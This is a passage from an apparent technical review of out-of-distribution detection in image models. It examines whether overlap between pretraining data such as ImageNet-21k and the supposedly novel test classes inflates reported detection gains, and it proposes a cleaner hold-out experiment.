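The appendix to *In or Out?* reports results separately for the 55 NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k and the nine that don't. Seven of the architectures tested come in two versions, one pretrained on ImageNet-21k and one trained only on ImageNet-1k. The table averages FPR95 over these seven pairs. Each cell gives the average for the ImageNet-1k-only versions first, then the average for those pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

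| Score | Nine classes outside ImageNet-21k (%) | 55 overlapping classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.5 → 65.4 | 68.9 → 55.0 |
| Maximum logit | 73.0 → 59.8 | 70.8 → 47.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 61.7 → 40.4 | 67.8 → 54.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 56.5 → 42.6 | 60.6 → 47.3 |

The extra pretraining improves detection on the nine classes with all four scores, so having seen the novel classes during pretraining can't explain the whole gain. This supports Müller and Hein's finding that ImageNet-21k pretraining gives the best detectors on NINCO, at least for supervised backbones.

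Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference in gains between classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k and classes outside it, but the averages suggest that the difference depends on the score. The two confidence scores improve about twice as much on the overlapping classes, by 14 points against 7 for maximum softmax probability and 23 against 13 for maximum logit. Relative Mahalanobis distance improves by 13 or 14 points on both groups. Plain Mahalanobis distance improves more on the classes outside ImageNet-21k, by 21 points against 13. Seeing the novel classes during pretraining may therefore inflate the gains of confidence scores in particular.

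Nine classes are too few to be sure of that, because a single unusual class can move the average by several points. The nine also include waffles, cupcakes, high heels and fireworks, which are not much like the fish, insects and octopuses that make up much of the other group. ImageNet-21k may also contain close relatives of the nine. A cactus species with no class of its own is still not very new to a backbone trained on other cacti.

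### The Species test

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to remove all overlap between the pretraining data and the novel classes. Their Species collection has over 700,000 iNaturalist photographs of more than 1,000 species, which they chose because ImageNet-21k has no class for them. They used a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k as the in-distribution data and tested a convolutional network, a ViT and an MLP-Mixer.

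Average AUROC was 53.7% to 54.7% with maximum softmax probability, which is barely above chance, and 61.9% to 63.2% with maximum logit. The ViT was no better than the other two models. Its AUROC with maximum logit was about 81% on microorganisms but only 47.5% on mammals. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that pretrained ViTs are far from solving detection at this scale.

This result doesn't show that the gains from pretraining disappear without overlap. The test didn't include versions of the models with less pretraining, so it can't measure a gain. The detectors also had to treat all of ImageNet-21k as in-distribution, which is a much harder task than separating new classes from the 1,000 in ImageNet-1k. And the experiment used only confidence scores, while the strongest results for ImageNet-21k models on CIFAR and NINCO came from Mahalanobis distance.

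The collection avoids one kind of contamination but has the other, since many of its OOD images show ID classes. Its largest group is fungi, which mostly overlaps with the ImageNet-1k class "mushroom", and 57% of the sampled images showed an ImageNet-1k object. If detectors can't tell those images from other ID images, the ViT's 61.9% with maximum logit would correspond to roughly 78% on the rest. This correction is rough because the rate of mislabelling probably differs between the ten groups.

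### Familiar classes and the pretraining objective

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, deliberately used OOD classes from the pretraining data. They froze backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1k and trained a linear probe on a smaller dataset such as CIFAR-10. Their OOD images came from ImageNet-1k classes that the smaller dataset doesn't have. The backbones had trained on other images from those classes, but not on the OOD images themselves.

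The table shows AUROC in percent for ResNet-50s with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and maximum softmax probability as the score. BYOL and SwAV match views of an image in different ways, and MoCo v2 uses contrastive learning. The iNaturalist and SUN images look like ImageNet photographs but belong to other classes.

| Pretraining | ImageNet-30 (familiar) | iNaturalist | SUN | ImageNet-30, backbone fine-tuned |
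|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 95.8 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 97.1 |
| BYOL | 86.0 | 83.6 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| SwAV | 81.1 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| MoCo v2 | 69.4 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

The supervised backbone does better on the familiar classes than on the unfamiliar ones, while SwAV and MoCo v2 do better on the unfamiliar ones. These differences may not come from familiarity alone, because the plants in iNaturalist and the scenes in SUN differ from ImageNet-30's objects in other ways too. Comparing backbones on the same images is safer. The supervised backbone leads SwAV by almost 15 points on the familiar classes, but is level with it on iNaturalist and about one point ahead on SUN.

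The gap on familiar classes is even larger for small ViTs. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the supervised ViT had an AUROC of 89.5% on ImageNet-30 and DINO had 56.6%, although DINO was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100. CLIP was similarly weak, with a linear probe on its ResNet-50 reaching only 61.1% when CIFAR-10 was ID.

Miyai and colleagues attribute the gap to how each objective arranges the features of familiar classes. Supervised pretraining pulls the features of a class together, so an OOD class forms a compact group that can lie entirely outside the regions assigned to ID classes. Self-supervised pretraining leaves the features of the same images more scattered, and some of them fall inside an ID region. The explanation is plausible, but the paper illustrates it with a drawing and doesn't measure how scattered the features are.

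The weakness largely disappears when the score is nearest-neighbour distance on the frozen features. With CIFAR-10 as ID, this score reached at least 99.9% on ImageNet-30 for every backbone pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and 98.9% for CLIP. Much of this separation could come from the blur of the enlarged CIFAR images. Caltech-101 is a fairer test because its images are ordinary photographs. There, switching from maximum softmax probability to nearest-neighbour distance raised MoCo v2 from 85.4% to 96.4% and DINO from 94.7% to 97.9%, about level with the supervised backbones.

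However, nearest-neighbour distance was worse than maximum softmax probability on all four ResNet-50s when CIFAR-10 was ID and CIFAR-100 was OOD. ViM, which combines features and logits, was the best of 12 scores when Miyai and colleagues averaged results over CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30.

These results are a reason to distrust comparisons of pretraining objectives when the OOD classes overlap with the pretraining labels. In the 2021 CIFAR experiments, for example, a supervised ViT beat DINO by about four points, and some of that lead may have come from pretraining on labels for the OOD classes. The effect was probably small, because both backbones were fine-tuned, and full fine-tuning reduces the problem (last column of the table).

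### New to the task or new to the backbone?

One could argue that it is legitimate for the pretraining data to contain the novel classes. Miyai and colleagues define OOD relative to the classes of the final task, so a parakeet is OOD for the garden-bird app even if its backbone was pretrained on parakeet images. The developers didn't choose the pretraining images to match the test, and users will upload pictures of things that are common on the web. A benchmark that excluded every class in the pretraining data would therefore underestimate how well the app works.

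This definition is right for a developer choosing a backbone for everyday photographs, who wants to know how often the finished system accepts a parakeet and doesn't need to know why it succeeds. The test should then contain about the same share of familiar classes as the system will encounter in use.

The stricter definition matters when a detector is meant to find things that nobody has catalogued, such as an undescribed beetle or a new kind of manufacturing fault. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even iNaturalist has no images for more than half of known species, so many species would be unfamiliar even to a backbone trained on the entire site. A detector that does well on parakeets because its backbone was trained on parakeets may do much worse on classes missing from the pretraining data. The stricter definition also matters for scientific claims that a larger dataset or a new objective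 produces generally better features.

### Specialised images

Medical and satellite images should overlap less with web photographs. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* recommends replacing images of everyday objects with pathology datasets such as CAMELYON16 and CAMELYON17 or satellite datasets such as EuroSAT and BigEarthNet.

Both the ID and the OOD images should come from the specialised domain. If everyday objects are ID and tissue slides are OOD, the pretraining data may contain no slides, but the two are so easy to tell apart that good results are little evidence that the model can detect new diseases. A more useful test would treat some tissue types as ID and another as OOD.

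Comparing a pathology backbone with a general one would bring back the original problem, because the pathology backbone probably has better features for tissue but is also more likely to have trained on the supposedly novel type. None of the studies discussed so far compares the two kinds of backbone on medical or satellite images, so it is unclear whether specialised pretraining would help detect new classes there.

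The results from other unusual data are mixed. Balachandran held out four kinds of document in turn, and Mahalanobis distance detected them with AUROCs between 86.2% and 93.7%. Posts from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, also tested in that study, were much harder to detect, and every ordinary detector scored between 51% and 60%. Balachandran removed each class from the fine-tuning data but not from the pretraining data, so these classes may not have been completely new to the models.

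NINCO includes a small test on 33 images of the cyanobacterium *M. wesenbergii*. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k accepted 97% of the images as in-distribution with maximum softmax probability, but only 3% with Mahalanobis distance. A ConvNeXt-B with the same pretraining data accepted 52% with Mahalanobis distance. The sample is small, and ImageNet-21k has a broad "microorganism" class, but these differences suggest that a backbone or score chosen on everyday photographs needs testing before it is used on other kinds of images.

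### What a clean experiment would hold out

A clean experiment would pretrain the same architecture three times. One version would use a small dataset, one a large dataset without the novel classes, and one the large dataset with them. If $A$ is the AUROC on the novel classes, the total gain splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{small}} = (A_{\text{held-out}} - A_{\text{small}}) + (A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{held-out}}).$$

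The gain from pretraining on a large dataset combines the benefit of broader data with the benefit of having seen the novel classes. Separating the two requires a second version of the dataset without the novel classes. Both versions should have the same number of images, so images of other classes should replace the removed ones.

To hold out parakeets, researchers would have to remove the images labelled "parakeet" and also search for parakeets under broader labels such as "parrot", under other names, and in the backgrounds of other pictures. For image-text pretraining, they would have to search the images as well as the captions, because many photographs of parakeets have captions that don't mention them. The fine-tuning data and the detector's reference data would need the same checks.

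A fourth version could keep the parakeet images but remove their labels, which would show whether supervised backbones benefit from the images or the labels. Holding out all parrots in one run and only parakeets in another would show how much the backbone learns from closely related classes. The experiment would need many held-out classes, because error rates for individual NINCO classes range from near 0% to near 100%.

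If a backbone is too expensive to retrain, researchers could test it on kinds of objects that first appeared after its training data was collected, such as newly released products. A new photograph of a parakeet would not be enough, because the training data may already include other photographs of parakeets. The bacterial DNA test described earlier similarly separated ID from OOD classes by their date of discovery.
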